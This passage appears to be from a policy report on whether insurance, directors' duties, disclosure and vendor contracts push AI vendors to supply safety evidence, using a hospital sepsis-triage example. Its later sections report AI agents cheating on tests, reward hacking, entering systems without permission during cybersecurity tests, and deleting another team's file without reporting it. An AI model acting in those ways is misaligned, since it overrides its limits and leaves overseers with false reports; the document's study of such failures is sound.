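It is less clear that the questions reduced losses. State of AI's *The AI Insurance Application Playbook* cites figures from the broker Marsh McLennan showing that companies with a strong second login check were 9% less likely to have a breach, and that each 25% increase in the use of monitoring software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood. Companies that had tested their response plans had 13% fewer serious incidents. But companies with these controls probably take other precautions too, so the controls may explain only part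 of the difference. Insurers also paid out a smaller share of their premiums after 2021, but they had raised premiums steeply, which lowers the share even if attacks do as much damage as before.

Cyber insurance is still the best evidence that an insurer's questions can change what companies do. It helped that insurers were losing money, that the controls were easy to describe on a form, and that companies could install them themselves. Sepsis-detection software meets none of these conditions very well. A hospital group can't fix the vendor's model when it misses cases, and the model's accuracy depends on the patients.

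The old questions are also a poor guide to AI risk. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest, as the company DLTASKOP, which Kenneally runs, aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk. But the point is plausible, because a second login check does not protect a patient whom software wrongly rates as able to wait. State of AI has collected twenty questions about AI from insurers' forms and brokers' advice, and notes that no single insurer asks them all.

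### AI exclusions in 2026

The US insurer W. R. Berkley wrote the best-known broad AI exclusion for directors' insurance. Jones Day (2026) reports that it applies to losses "based on, arising out of, or attributable to" the use of AI, and that its definition of AI starts with "any machine-based system". That would cover a plain risk score as well as a chatbot, so a derivative suit over the triage deaths would almost certainly be uninsured. The third factor in the illustration would rise from 1% to nearly 100%, and each director's expected cost from $100 to nearly $10,000.

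Some exclusions are narrower. Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) quotes one that is limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, used "by the insured". It might not cover a conventional risk score, but it would probably cover an AI agent that uses a language model to read patients' charts. However, the exclusion also applies to any claim "in any way involving" such use, so an insurer might try to invoke it because a manager had used a chatbot to summarise safety reports for the board.

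The exclusions that have spread fastest on paper are for a different kind of policy. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes standard forms for US insurers, has issued three for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures people or damages property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what they remove:

- The first excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as libel) arising from generative AI.
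- The second excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- The third excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

The third form could affect the triage vendor more than the hospital group. If the vendor's product used a language model and its insurer had added this form, the vendor might have to face the families' claims without that cover. It would then have a stronger reason to test the software, but less money to compensate the hospital if the tests missed something. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) lists medical triage among the uses of AI that may now cause uninsured injuries. Jeziorski works for a broker and advises companies to buy AI cover.

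Insurers can choose whether to use the Verisk forms. Jones Day thinks insurers could adopt them widely, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Jergler, has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force. This count does not show what share of businesses have lost cover.

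### How common exclusions and questions are in directors' policies

*The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, reports that several insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in directors' and employment policies. Rough Notes, a trade magazine, names AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Great American and QBE as insurers that have developed provisions restricting cover for AI claims.

Brokers say that insurers seldom use AI exclusions in directors' policies. Gallagher's executives told Snape that insurers had stopped short of imposing broad AI exclusions there. *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (Intelligent Insurer, 2026) reports that panellists at a July event held by the broker Willis called explicit exclusions rare. These accounts are compatible with the existence of such exclusions, because an insurer can write one and rarely use it. Brokers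 arrange many renewals each year, so their accounts are a better guide to what companies sign than the existence of an exclusion is, though large brokers' clients may get better terms than smaller companies.

Most directors' policies therefore don't mention AI, and a claim would depend on their ordinary wording. Eileen Yuen of Gallagher expects that to change as losses appear, as it did with cyber risk. Even then, an exclusion could make directors more careful only if they knew about it. Kenneally says that most companies have not bought AI policies and that many have lost AI cover without knowing it.

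Accounts of underwriters' questions also conflict. PropertyCasualty360 (2026), a trade publication, wrote in January that insurers were demanding disclosures about AI governance. Jennifer Sharkey of Gallagher told Snape that insurers had considered special AI questionnaires for directors' insurance but had largely resisted using them. Some underwriters may ask about AI in a meeting without requiring a form. According to Sharkey, they want companies not to be "overly aggressive with their AI disclosures", which has little to do with vendors.

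### What shareholders have sued over

Insurers' interest in disclosures makes sense, given the suits they have had to pay for. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted 15 AI-related class actions by investors in federal courts in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. All 15 relied on Section 10(b), the main US ban on deceiving investors.

Seven of the 15 AI suits concerned companies that develop AI, and several others concerned data centres or hardware. Only three concerned companies that used AI to improve existing products, and one of those also concerned AI development. AI suits made up 13% of the filings that Cornerstone analysed but 73% of the fall in market value linked to those filings. The 73% includes losses with other causes and does not measure damages, but it may explain why underwriters worry more about highly valued technology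 companies than about a hospital group's software.

The case against CVS Health is closer to the hospital example. CVS owns Aetna, a large health insurer. Investors allege that it used algorithms to reject requests for expensive care after a hospital stay, and that it credited its profits to other causes. On 27 August 2026 Judge Margaret Garnett, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed.

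BFA (2026), a law firm for the investors, quotes the judge's finding that CVS's use of AI and prior authorisation, the requirement that insurers approve treatment in advance, had produced "a whopping $1.1 billion in savings". CVS had nevertheless named other factors as the main drivers of its success. The surviving claims rest on "actionable half-truths", statements that mislead by leaving something out, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. The judge refused in October to reconsider, and both sides have until June 2027 to gather evidence, according to *Louisiana Sheriffs Pension and Relief Fund v. CVS Health Corporation, et al*, a page by BLB&G, another of the investors' law firms. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

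The investors allege that the algorithms did what managers wanted and that the company deceived them about where the money came from. An outside test could have shown how often the algorithms denied care that patients needed, but it would also have made the company's silence harder to defend. A company worried only about investor suits might therefore prefer not to commission such a test.

More often, investors accuse a company of exaggerating what its AI can do, which lawyers call AI washing. The best defence is evidence that the AI does what the company said. If the hospital group told investors that its triage software had shortened waiting times, its directors would want reliable figures to support that. They would need figures on missed sepsis mainly if the group had also called the software safe, or if it knew of a problem that made the claim about waiting times misleading.

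Insurers do expect other kinds of claim. Chubb's guide for corporate risk managers lists oversight failures, disclosure, AI washing and regulatory investigations among directors' AI exposures. If shareholders start to win settlements over failed AI oversight, underwriters will have a reason to ask how a board checks its vendors.

### Insurance that depends on testing

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, makes testing a condition of insurance. Fortune (2025) reported its launch and its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. To be certified, a company submits its AI agent to an audit and repeated technical tests. Insurers can then offer the company cover for the agent's failures.

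LRQA, a firm that sells related assessments, describes an audit of the company's policies, controls and technical safeguards, along with thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. The tests cover false answers, attempts to make the agent break its rules, and instructions hidden in the text it reads. Quarterly testing partly solves a problem with SOC 2 reports, which can describe a version of the software that the vendor has since replaced.

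Uptake appears small. LRQA names three early adopters, UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs, all of which sell AI agents to businesses. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says the certificate allowed "leading insurers" to underwrite AI-specific cover for the first time, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026. This funding reflects its investors' hopes and is weak evidence of how many policies it has sold.

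AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor pays, as companies paid the credit rating agencies whose ratings proved too generous before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed. How well this incentive works depends on how AIUC and other insurers split the losses, and on whether the tests predict an agent's behaviour in real use.

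Other insurers sell similar cover. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* mentions products from Munich Re and from Armilla, a start-up that works with Lloyd's of London, and State of AI puts Armilla's maximum cover at $25 million. Fenwick thinks these products are at an early stage and not yet widely adopted. Fenwick also describes companies that insure their own AI risks through a captive, an insurance company that the buyer owns. A hospital group with a captive would bear the cost of any disaster itself, so it would still have a financial reason to test the software.

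The AIUC-1 adopters are vendors, and they seem to want the certificate for much the same reason they want a SOC 2 report. ElevenLabs presents its certificate as a way to reassure business customers. Those customers may have boards that worry about lawsuits, but they may equally want a vendor that can pay for its mistakes, since many vendors cap their liability at a month's fee.

Neely argues that "An uninsurable agent is an undeployable one", but Kenneally's remark that most companies have not bought AI insurance suggests otherwise. Neely also advises directors to ask who insures their AI vendors and what the policy excludes. This would be an easy and useful question for a hospital group's board, because the exclusions would show which failures an insurer had declined to cover.

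### Which kind of insurance would create more demand

A broad exclusion gives directors more to lose but doesn't reward them for gathering evidence that their AI is safe. Under Berkley's wording, a hospital group that had tested its triage software thoroughly would have no more cover than one that hadn't tested it. Uninsured directors might well want better software, since a disaster would cost them their own money. But they could first ask the insurer to remove the exclusion, which Haynes Boone says is often negotiable, or move to an insurer that doesn't use it. Both options are easy while insurers are competing for customers, and neither requires anything from the software vendor.

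If every insurer adopted the exclusion at once, directors could not avoid it as easily. Some might then ask vendors for proof, but others would decline to serve on boards or would restrict the company's use of AI.

Insurance that depends on testing is a more direct source of demand, because the insurer specifies the evidence and can refuse to renew without it. But so far few companies buy it, and it covers the vendor's liability without changing the directors' policy. An insurer could link the two by excluding AI claims from directors' policies and restoring that cover for companies that hold independent test results for their most important systems. Gallagher's executives did not describe such an offer to Snape, but they expect specialised products once companies use AI on a larger scale and insurers have seen more claims.

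Non-profit hospitals would probably feel even this pressure differently. In the 2005 survey that Baker and Griffith cite, employees brought 92% of the claims against participating non-profits. An insurer with that claims record would have more reason to ask a non-profit hospital about AI that screens job applicants than about AI that sorts patients.

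## What boards say about AI and what buyers put in their contracts

Directors usually ask lawyers what the Caremark duty requires for AI. Law firms published plenty of advice on this in 2026, most of it about the company's own committees, minutes and audits. Some of it concerned vendors, but it binds a vendor only if the company turns it into a contract term that the vendor accepts.

### What lawyers tell boards

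In *Operational AI Washing* (2026), Coleman, King and Janvier, three lawyers at the firm Akerman, tell boards to make a named committee responsible for AI, record directors' questions in the minutes, have internal auditors examine the company's models, and compare public claims about AI with technical records. In their example of good minutes, a committee asks management about a backlog in validating an underwriting model and requests written answers within 30 days. The article doesn't mention vendors, although an internal auditor who examined a purchased model would need some of the vendor's documents.

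Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* goes a little further, advising boards to ask for regular reports and a list of the company's AI uses, ranked by risk. It also advises them to confirm that controls work in practice, through internal audits, independent assessments or compliance tests of high-risk uses. For the hospital group, an independent assessment could mean running the triage software on past sepsis patients or having a consultant read the hospital's policies.

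*AI in the Boardroom*, by Bafus, Bell and Grasso of Fenwick, recommends a governance framework that covers the AI a company buys as well as the AI it builds. It also suggests setting security standards for providers of the AI tools directors themselves use. Those standards would protect board papers but would not protect patients.

Meson gives the most specific advice on vendors. It recommends that counsel negotiate either a right to audit the vendor or a third-party attestation, such as a SOC 2 report or certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The contract should also define performance metrics and require the vendor to fix shortfalls. Of these terms, only the metrics would give the hospital information about missed sepsis, and only if they covered it. Meson adds that audit rights are useless to a company with no process for using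 them.

Akerman, Morrison Foerster and Fenwick sell advice on board oversight, so they have a reason to stress directors' exposure. Morrison Foerster published its note ahead of its own event for board advisers. Their focus on minutes is still sound, because minutes can decide Delaware cases. Meson has no advice to sell, but is in-house counsel at an investment bank, and regulators have long told banks to check their suppliers. Meson's advice on questioning vendors, the most detailed of all, may therefore reflect financial regulation as much as Caremark. Cleary Gottlieb and Akin also advise companies to check outside AI.

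### What companies disclose

Listed US companies describe their boards in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting. Several organisations count the AI disclosures in these statements. *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) reports the results for Fortune 100 companies on behalf of the accounting firm EY. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) gives the sample as 80 of those companies. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) covers the S&P 100 for Glass Lewis, which advises institutional investors on how to vote. Its main rival, ISS, examined 3,048 companies in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026). *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) has the newest figures, from EY's review of that season.

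| Companies | Board oversight of AI | Company policy on AI | A director with AI experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune 100, 2025 (Niemann, Morrison) | 40% (by a committee) | Not counted | 35% |
| S&P 100, 2025 (Wenger) | 54% | 45% | Not counted |
| 3,048 US companies, January 2026 (ISS) | 8% | 9% | 16% |
| S&P 500, 2026 (Henderson and Smith) | Not counted | Not counted | 37% |

The largest companies disclose far more about AI oversight than the rest. Shareholders' lawyers have the most to gain from suing these companies, which fits the idea that the risk of being sued drives oversight. But the largest companies also use more AI, employ more lawyers and hear more often from large investors, which explains the gap just as well. A company may oversee AI without disclosing it.

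If boards turned their concern into rules for the company, companies whose boards oversee AI should have AI policies much more often than other companies. In the S&P 100, 28% of companies disclosed both board oversight of AI and an AI policy. Wenger's figures imply that about 52% of companies with board oversight had a policy, compared with about 37% of those without it. With only 100 companies, chance could produce a difference of that size.

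Disclosure of AI risk is growing faster than AI expertise on boards. In Niemann's sample, the share of companies that named AI among the risks the board oversees rose from 16% to 48% in a year. The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% to 83% between 2023 and 2025, according to PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). A risk warning takes little effort to write, and it helps the company if investors later claim that it hid the danger. According to the same release, the share of S&P 500 directors with AI expertise rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025.

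None of these counts shows what a company asked its vendors. Wenger compared Meta, Citigroup and Lockheed Martin on six points: board oversight, directors' AI skills, director education, an AI policy, discussion of AI risks, and shareholder proposals on AI. Lockheed did best, with roles for the full board and three committees. A hospital group would do equally well on these six points whether it insisted on independent tests of its triage software or relied on the vendor's brochure.

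Cybersecurity disclosures became more concrete in a few years, and AI disclosures could do the same. According to Niemann, 4% of Fortune 100 companies said they followed an outside security framework in 2019, and 73% said so in 2025. But such a framework mostly concerns the company's own defences.

### Pressure from investors and the SEC

Shareholders can vote against a director without proving bad faith, so investors' voting policies could put pressure on boards where the Caremark duty does not. According to Weil's *Glass Lewis Policies Affecting Director Elections* (2026), Glass Lewis may oppose individual directors after an AI-related incident if there is evidence that poor oversight or management of AI materially harmed shareholders. The hospital group's directors could therefore buy untested triage software and face no opposition on that ground until it had failed and cost shareholders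 money. Glass Lewis is stricter on environmental and social issues, where it may oppose directors of large companies that fail to disclose how the board oversees those issues.

Directors rarely lose these votes. S&P 500 directors received 96% support on average in 2026, and the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees received 97%, according to Henderson and Smith.

In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65% of US investors thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI governance and ethics. Institutions representing $55 trillion in assets told EY they wanted boards to explain their oversight structures, education and accountability (EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*). A board can meet these requests just by describing its own structure and practices.

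Shareholders who want more can put a proposal to a vote, but that is becoming harder. About 300 proposals reached a vote at S&P 500 companies in 2026, 43% fewer than in 2024. In September the SEC proposed to drop the rule that requires companies to publish shareholder proposals, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

The SEC also declined to ask for more disclosure about AI. On 4 December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend AI disclosure guidelines (SEC, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*). Under the recommendation, companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees it, and report material uses of it, both internal and for consumers (Crowell & Moring, *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*,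 2025).

The committee can only advise. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rejected the idea the same day, saying existing rules already require companies to report material information about AI (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025)). In March 2026 he said that "disclosure checklists" were no substitute for disclosure based on what matters to investors (Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026)).

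The agency has since shown more interest in what AI companies tell investors. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October that it was examining their disclosures as worries grew about an AI bubble (Prentice (2026), in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). A month later President Trump said that the SEC planned to make companies use the term "super intelligence" in an effort to rebrand AI (Bramwell (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of 'Super Intelligence' Term*). Neither step would lead a hospital group to question its triage vendor. The committee's recommendation might have indirectly led it to do so, since managers who must describe a system to investors tend to ask more questions about it first.

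### What directors and buyers say in surveys

Surveys of directors mostly measure how much attention boards pay to AI. In 2025 Deloitte surveyed almost 700 directors and executives in 56 countries. About a third said AI was not on their board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey, and two-thirds said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. The directors' association NACD surveyed US public company directors the same year and found that about 62% of boards set aside time to discuss AI, but only about 27% had written AI governance into a committee's charter. Deloitte's respondents came from many countries where shareholders can't easily sue directors, so their growing interest is hard to attribute to Delaware law.

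Meson cites IBM research for the claim that 63% of organisations have no AI governance policy or are still developing one. The figure comes from IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which covered only organisations that had recently suffered a breach. These organisations may well be less careful than most, so the figure may be too high for organisations in general.

A company can also have an AI policy without asking its vendors for evidence. The best survey on this is from 2023, when MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group questioned 1,240 people at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Of the organisations, 78% used AI from outside suppliers, and more than half used only outside AI. One in five of those that used outside AI did not evaluate its risks at all.

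The other four-fifths used at least one evaluation method, but the survey counted methods as different as contract clauses about responsible AI, reviews by the buyer's own staff, and certification or audits of the vendor. A hospital that added one sentence to its contract would count alongside one that ran the software on 10,000 old patient records. Organisations that used seven methods found AI failures about twice as often as those that used three (51% against 24%). Those using seven may have looked harder, or they may have taken more precautions because their systems were riskier.

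The survey predates most companies' use of generative AI, and respondents probably overstated their employers' diligence because they were describing their own workplaces. Meson writes that large companies' purchasing staff now routinely ask vendors about AI governance, including a list of the vendor's AI systems, its approval procedures, its alignment with a recognised framework, and evidence that it monitors performance. Only the last item concerns how the software behaves. Meson gives no figures for how many buyers ask or how many reject vendors over poor answers.

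### What the contracts contain

Meson's claim that 88% of AI vendors limited their liability to a month's fee probably exaggerates how low the caps are. Meson took the figure from the law firm Jones Walker. A 2025 article from a legal technology centre at Stanford Law School gives the same 88% as the share of vendors that capped their liability at all, based on data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Only 38% of the contracts in that data capped the customer's liability, so the terms still favoured the vendor.

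Liability caps are usually higher than a month's fee. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic limited most liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. If the triage vendor paid one of them $300,000 a year for its model, and a fault in the model contributed to several deaths, the vendor could usually recover no more than $300,000. The families' claims could be many times larger.

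The same standard terms met some of Meson's recommendations better than others.

| What Meson recommends | Standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 |
|---|---|
| No training on the customer's data without consent | Promised by default |
| Audit rights or an attestation | Security attestations such as SOC 2 available to customers |
| Indemnity for intellectual property claims, data breaches and breaches of regulation | Mainly for intellectual property claims |
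| Performance metrics, with a duty to fix shortfalls | No promise that answers are accurate; the customer must check them |

Model makers offered business customers an intellectual property indemnity, a promise to cover their losses from certain claims, because customers worried that a model's output might copy someone's protected work. This shows that model makers will change their terms when enough buyers object to the same thing. They made a similar concession on data protection, and both concessions addressed risks that a buyer's legal department could easily recognise. Buyers have not pressed as hard for accuracy, partly because a model maker can't know what every customer will use its model for.

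Some terms place demands on the buyer instead. Google's terms for developers using its Gemini models through its standard programming interface barred use in clinical practice. Anthropic's usage policy required a qualified professional to review certain high-risk outputs, including some in health care. A triage vendor that signed such terms would have to show that it had met the model maker's conditions, and the hospital group's lawyers should ask whether it had. If the vendor had broken them, it might lose the right to use the model, and its customers would suddenly lose their triage software.

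### Who can negotiate

A handful of companies make the most capable models and sell them to a very large number of customers. Most buyers can only get the standard terms. If a small company asked for the right to inspect a model maker's safety tests, the model maker would probably refer it to a web page instead.

The hospital group has more bargaining power with its triage vendor than the vendor has with the model maker. A large hospital group's contract could be a big part of the vendor's revenue, so the vendor might well agree to a test on the hospital's past patient records and to give notice before it changes the software. But the vendor is a minor customer of the model maker, and it can't pass on evidence it never received, such as results from tests of whether the underlying model behaves differently when it is being checked.

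Large buyers can ask for more. In April 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, published an open letter in which its head of information security asked suppliers to show continuously that their security controls worked instead of relying on yearly compliance checks. The bank gave incidents at its own suppliers as a reason and did not appeal to directors' liability. The request covered security, not how AI models behave, but few buyers could have made it publicly and expected an answer.

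Smaller buyers can negotiate together, as most US hospitals do when they buy supplies through group purchasing organisations. If one of these organisations required a test of missed sepsis cases in its contracts, triage vendors would be under pressure to run it. But its members would include non-profit hospitals, whose directors don't face shareholder suits, so the requirement would be weak evidence that the Caremark duty had created the demand, even if for-profit members had proposed it.

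### Banks and government hospitals as a comparison

Banks have shareholders who can sue, as *Stone v. Ritter* showed, and supervisors who examine how the banks use models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of models, telling banks to check the models they buy as well as those they build. The agencies expected vendors to explain how they had developed a model, supply test results showing that it worked, and state its limits. The hospital group needs much the same from its triage vendor.

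Further guidance in 2023 advised banks to negotiate rights to audit suppliers of all kinds and to receive the results of independent reviews. It made the board ultimately responsible for overseeing the programme. Meson reports that supervisors apply the model guidance to AI. In February 2026 the US Treasury added a risk framework for AI in finance, which more than a hundred financial institutions helped to develop. It sets out 230 control objectives and describes what counts as effective evidence for each. Retailers and hospitals have no comparable guide to what evidence they should collect.

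Other regulators also hold buyers responsible for AI they get from outside vendors. The FTC took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for inadequately testing and monitoring a facial recognition system it had bought. But a retailer learns of that expectation from a case against another company, while a bank hears it from the examiner who will visit next year.

Government agencies help to isolate the cause, because they have no shareholders. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs about 170 medical centres. If one of them bought the same triage software as the hospital group, the software would come under an April 2025 White House policy that requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. The policy presumes that software for diagnosing patients, assessing their risk or treating them is high-impact. An agency that can't see inside the model must test it another way, for example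 by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement. A companion memo tells agencies to write purchasing contracts that let them keep checking performance.

The Biden administration had required similar testing in 2024, so the demand continued through a change of president and a sharp turn in AI policy. In December 2025 the White House also told agencies to require documents from vendors of large language models, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, but the main purpose was to enforce an executive order on political neutrality. The buyer's purpose determines what the documents cover.

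Veterans' hospitals and banks therefore have written instructions to obtain the evidence, while the listed hospital group, whose directors owe the Caremark duty, has only its lawyers' advice. Regulation and purchasing policy easily explain this difference, which would be hard to explain if directors' duties were the main source of demand.

Instructions don't guarantee compliance, though. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that most of the agencies' lists of their own AI uses were incomplete or inaccurate. An agency that doesn't know what AI it has can't have tested all of it. Banks also had a direct financial reason to check models, since a bad credit model loses them money. They employed people who could do these checks long before they bought generative AI.

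A change in supervision would be a better test than comparing sectors. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they need not validate their models every year and could fit the work to their size and risks. If those banks now ask vendors for less while their directors' duties stay the same, examiners probably prompted the earlier requests.

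## Whether the safety evidence AI vendors offer can be checked

A contract that requires the triage vendor to give the hospital group safety evidence benefits patients only if a vendor with safe software can meet the requirement more easily than a vendor with unsafe software. That depends largely on how much it costs each of them to produce the evidence.

### When evidence separates safe vendors from unsafe ones

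Evidence distinguishes safe vendors from unsafe ones when producing it costs a safe vendor less than the sale is worth and costs an unsafe vendor more than the sale is worth. The economist Michael Spence set out this kind of condition in 1973 to explain why a degree can impress employers even if the student learned nothing useful. Able students find the degree easier to get, so they are more likely to think it worth the effort.

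Suppose the hospital contract would bring a vendor $400,000 in profit, and the hospital will buy only software that passes an independent test of how often it misses sepsis. The test costs $60,000. A vendor with good software would pay only for the test. A vendor with bad software would first have to spend $900,000 on repairs, so a pass would cost it $960,000. Only the vendor with good software would profit from taking the test, so the hospital can trust the result.

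If the test is replaced with a certificate for written procedures that costs any vendor $30,000, both vendors buy it. If half the vendors in the market have unsafe software, so do half of the certified ones. The hospital learns nothing from the certificate, and vendors will probably add its cost to their prices. The result is worse if well-known safe vendors don't bother to get certified, as happened with the TRUSTe privacy seal.

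Real tests are less exact than the $60,000 one because software can pass by luck. Suppose unsafe software passes one time in five and safe software 19 times in 20. One attempt gives an unsafe vendor a 20% chance of a $400,000 contract, which is worth $80,000 on average, so it will pay the $60,000 fee. If 100 safe and 100 unsafe vendors each take the test once, 95 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones pass. About 17% of the vendors that pass are unsafe, compared with half of those that took the test.

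But the test stops working if vendors can retake it in private and show the hospital only the pass. The unsafe vendor needs five attempts on average, at a total cost of $300,000, and still makes money, so every vendor ends up with a pass.

Vendors have more reason to spend money on passing a test when more buyers accept it. If ten hospitals accept the same test, $4 million is at stake, and the unsafe vendor will find it worth spending $960,000 to pass. Patients gain if it spends the money on better software. But if it can obtain the test cases and tune its software to them instead, the test becomes less reliable as more hospitals accept it.

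### What is on offer

In a system card, an AI developer describes a new model and reports its own safety tests. Certification firms issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Outsiders also test models directly. The security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs its own tests. METR, a non-profit that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, also reviews developers' claims about risk. AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, proposes regular audits of leading developers, graded by how much the auditor can examine.

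| Evidence | Who pays | Who sees the data | What it measures | Reliability or alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | Developer, sometimes outside testers | Abilities, safeguards against misuse, behaviour in staged situations | Both |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Vendor | Certification firm | Policies and procedures for managing AI | Neither directly |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan | Gray Swan; anyone can read the scores | Cheating, resistance to attacks and misuse | Mostly alignment and misuse |
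| AISI's tests | UK government | AISI, and partly the developer | Dangerous abilities, behaviour under weak supervision | Mostly alignment and misuse |
| METR's reviews | METR, with free model access from developers | METR; the developer can redact the public version | Whether a developer's claims about risk hold up | Mostly alignment and catastrophic risk |
| Graded audits (proposed) | Probably the developer | Auditor, with more access at higher grades | Safety and security practices, and claims about them | Both |

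Customers' requests were a major reason for only one piece of the existing evidence, the ISO certificate. Governments, non-profits and a start-up with its own commercial reasons produced the most informative tests, so these tests only weakly support the idea that buyers' boards get vendors to provide evidence.

### Certificates and system cards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires a company to write an AI policy, assign responsibility, assess risks and effects on people, and keep improving. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. A certification firm reads the documents and interviews staff, then returns every year until the certificate expires after three years. The firm does not run the company's models on test cases. Buyers usually see the certificate but not the firm's findings.

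A careless triage vendor could write the required procedures almost as easily as a careful one, so the certificate resembles the $30,000 example. It may still help a little, because the standard requires a company to keep records that a buyer can ask for. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. Its models later got into other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, and an audit of procedures is unlikely to reveal that sort of behaviour.

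Buyers have good reason to believe a developer that reports faults in its own models, because it gains little from inventing them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three cybersecurity incidents in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth that the search had missed. Staff found the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR, so the prospect of an outside reader improved the company's own search. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

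Favorable results in a system card need more checking. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, without an audit for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 tasks and audited the record of each run. The models had cheated in 37.1% of passes, for example by searching the web for a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%.

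These are averages, so they don't show how inaccurate Opus 4.6's own score was. An inflated hacking score errs on the side of caution because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but an inflated score in a test of a triage agent would make the agent look more competent than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that a model can appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the test.

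Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue that the danger from its models is low. METR (2026) found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated AI research, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. METR also noted that the report drew heavily on evidence outside its public text, including internal tests and monitoring.

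The August report shows how a public version can be accurate and still reassure readers more than the full one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public text said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private text put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. A hospital director would see only the public text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

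### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan's tracker is the best current example of alignment evidence that a buyer could act on. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent reaches its target by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. A triage agent would make the same kind of error if it marked patients as seen when no one had seen them.

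Each model faced 25 scenarios, and the testers ran every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A hospital group that learned its triage agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash could reasonably ask the vendor to switch models. Smaller differences between models are less useful. For example, the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over a model at 8.0% may be slight.

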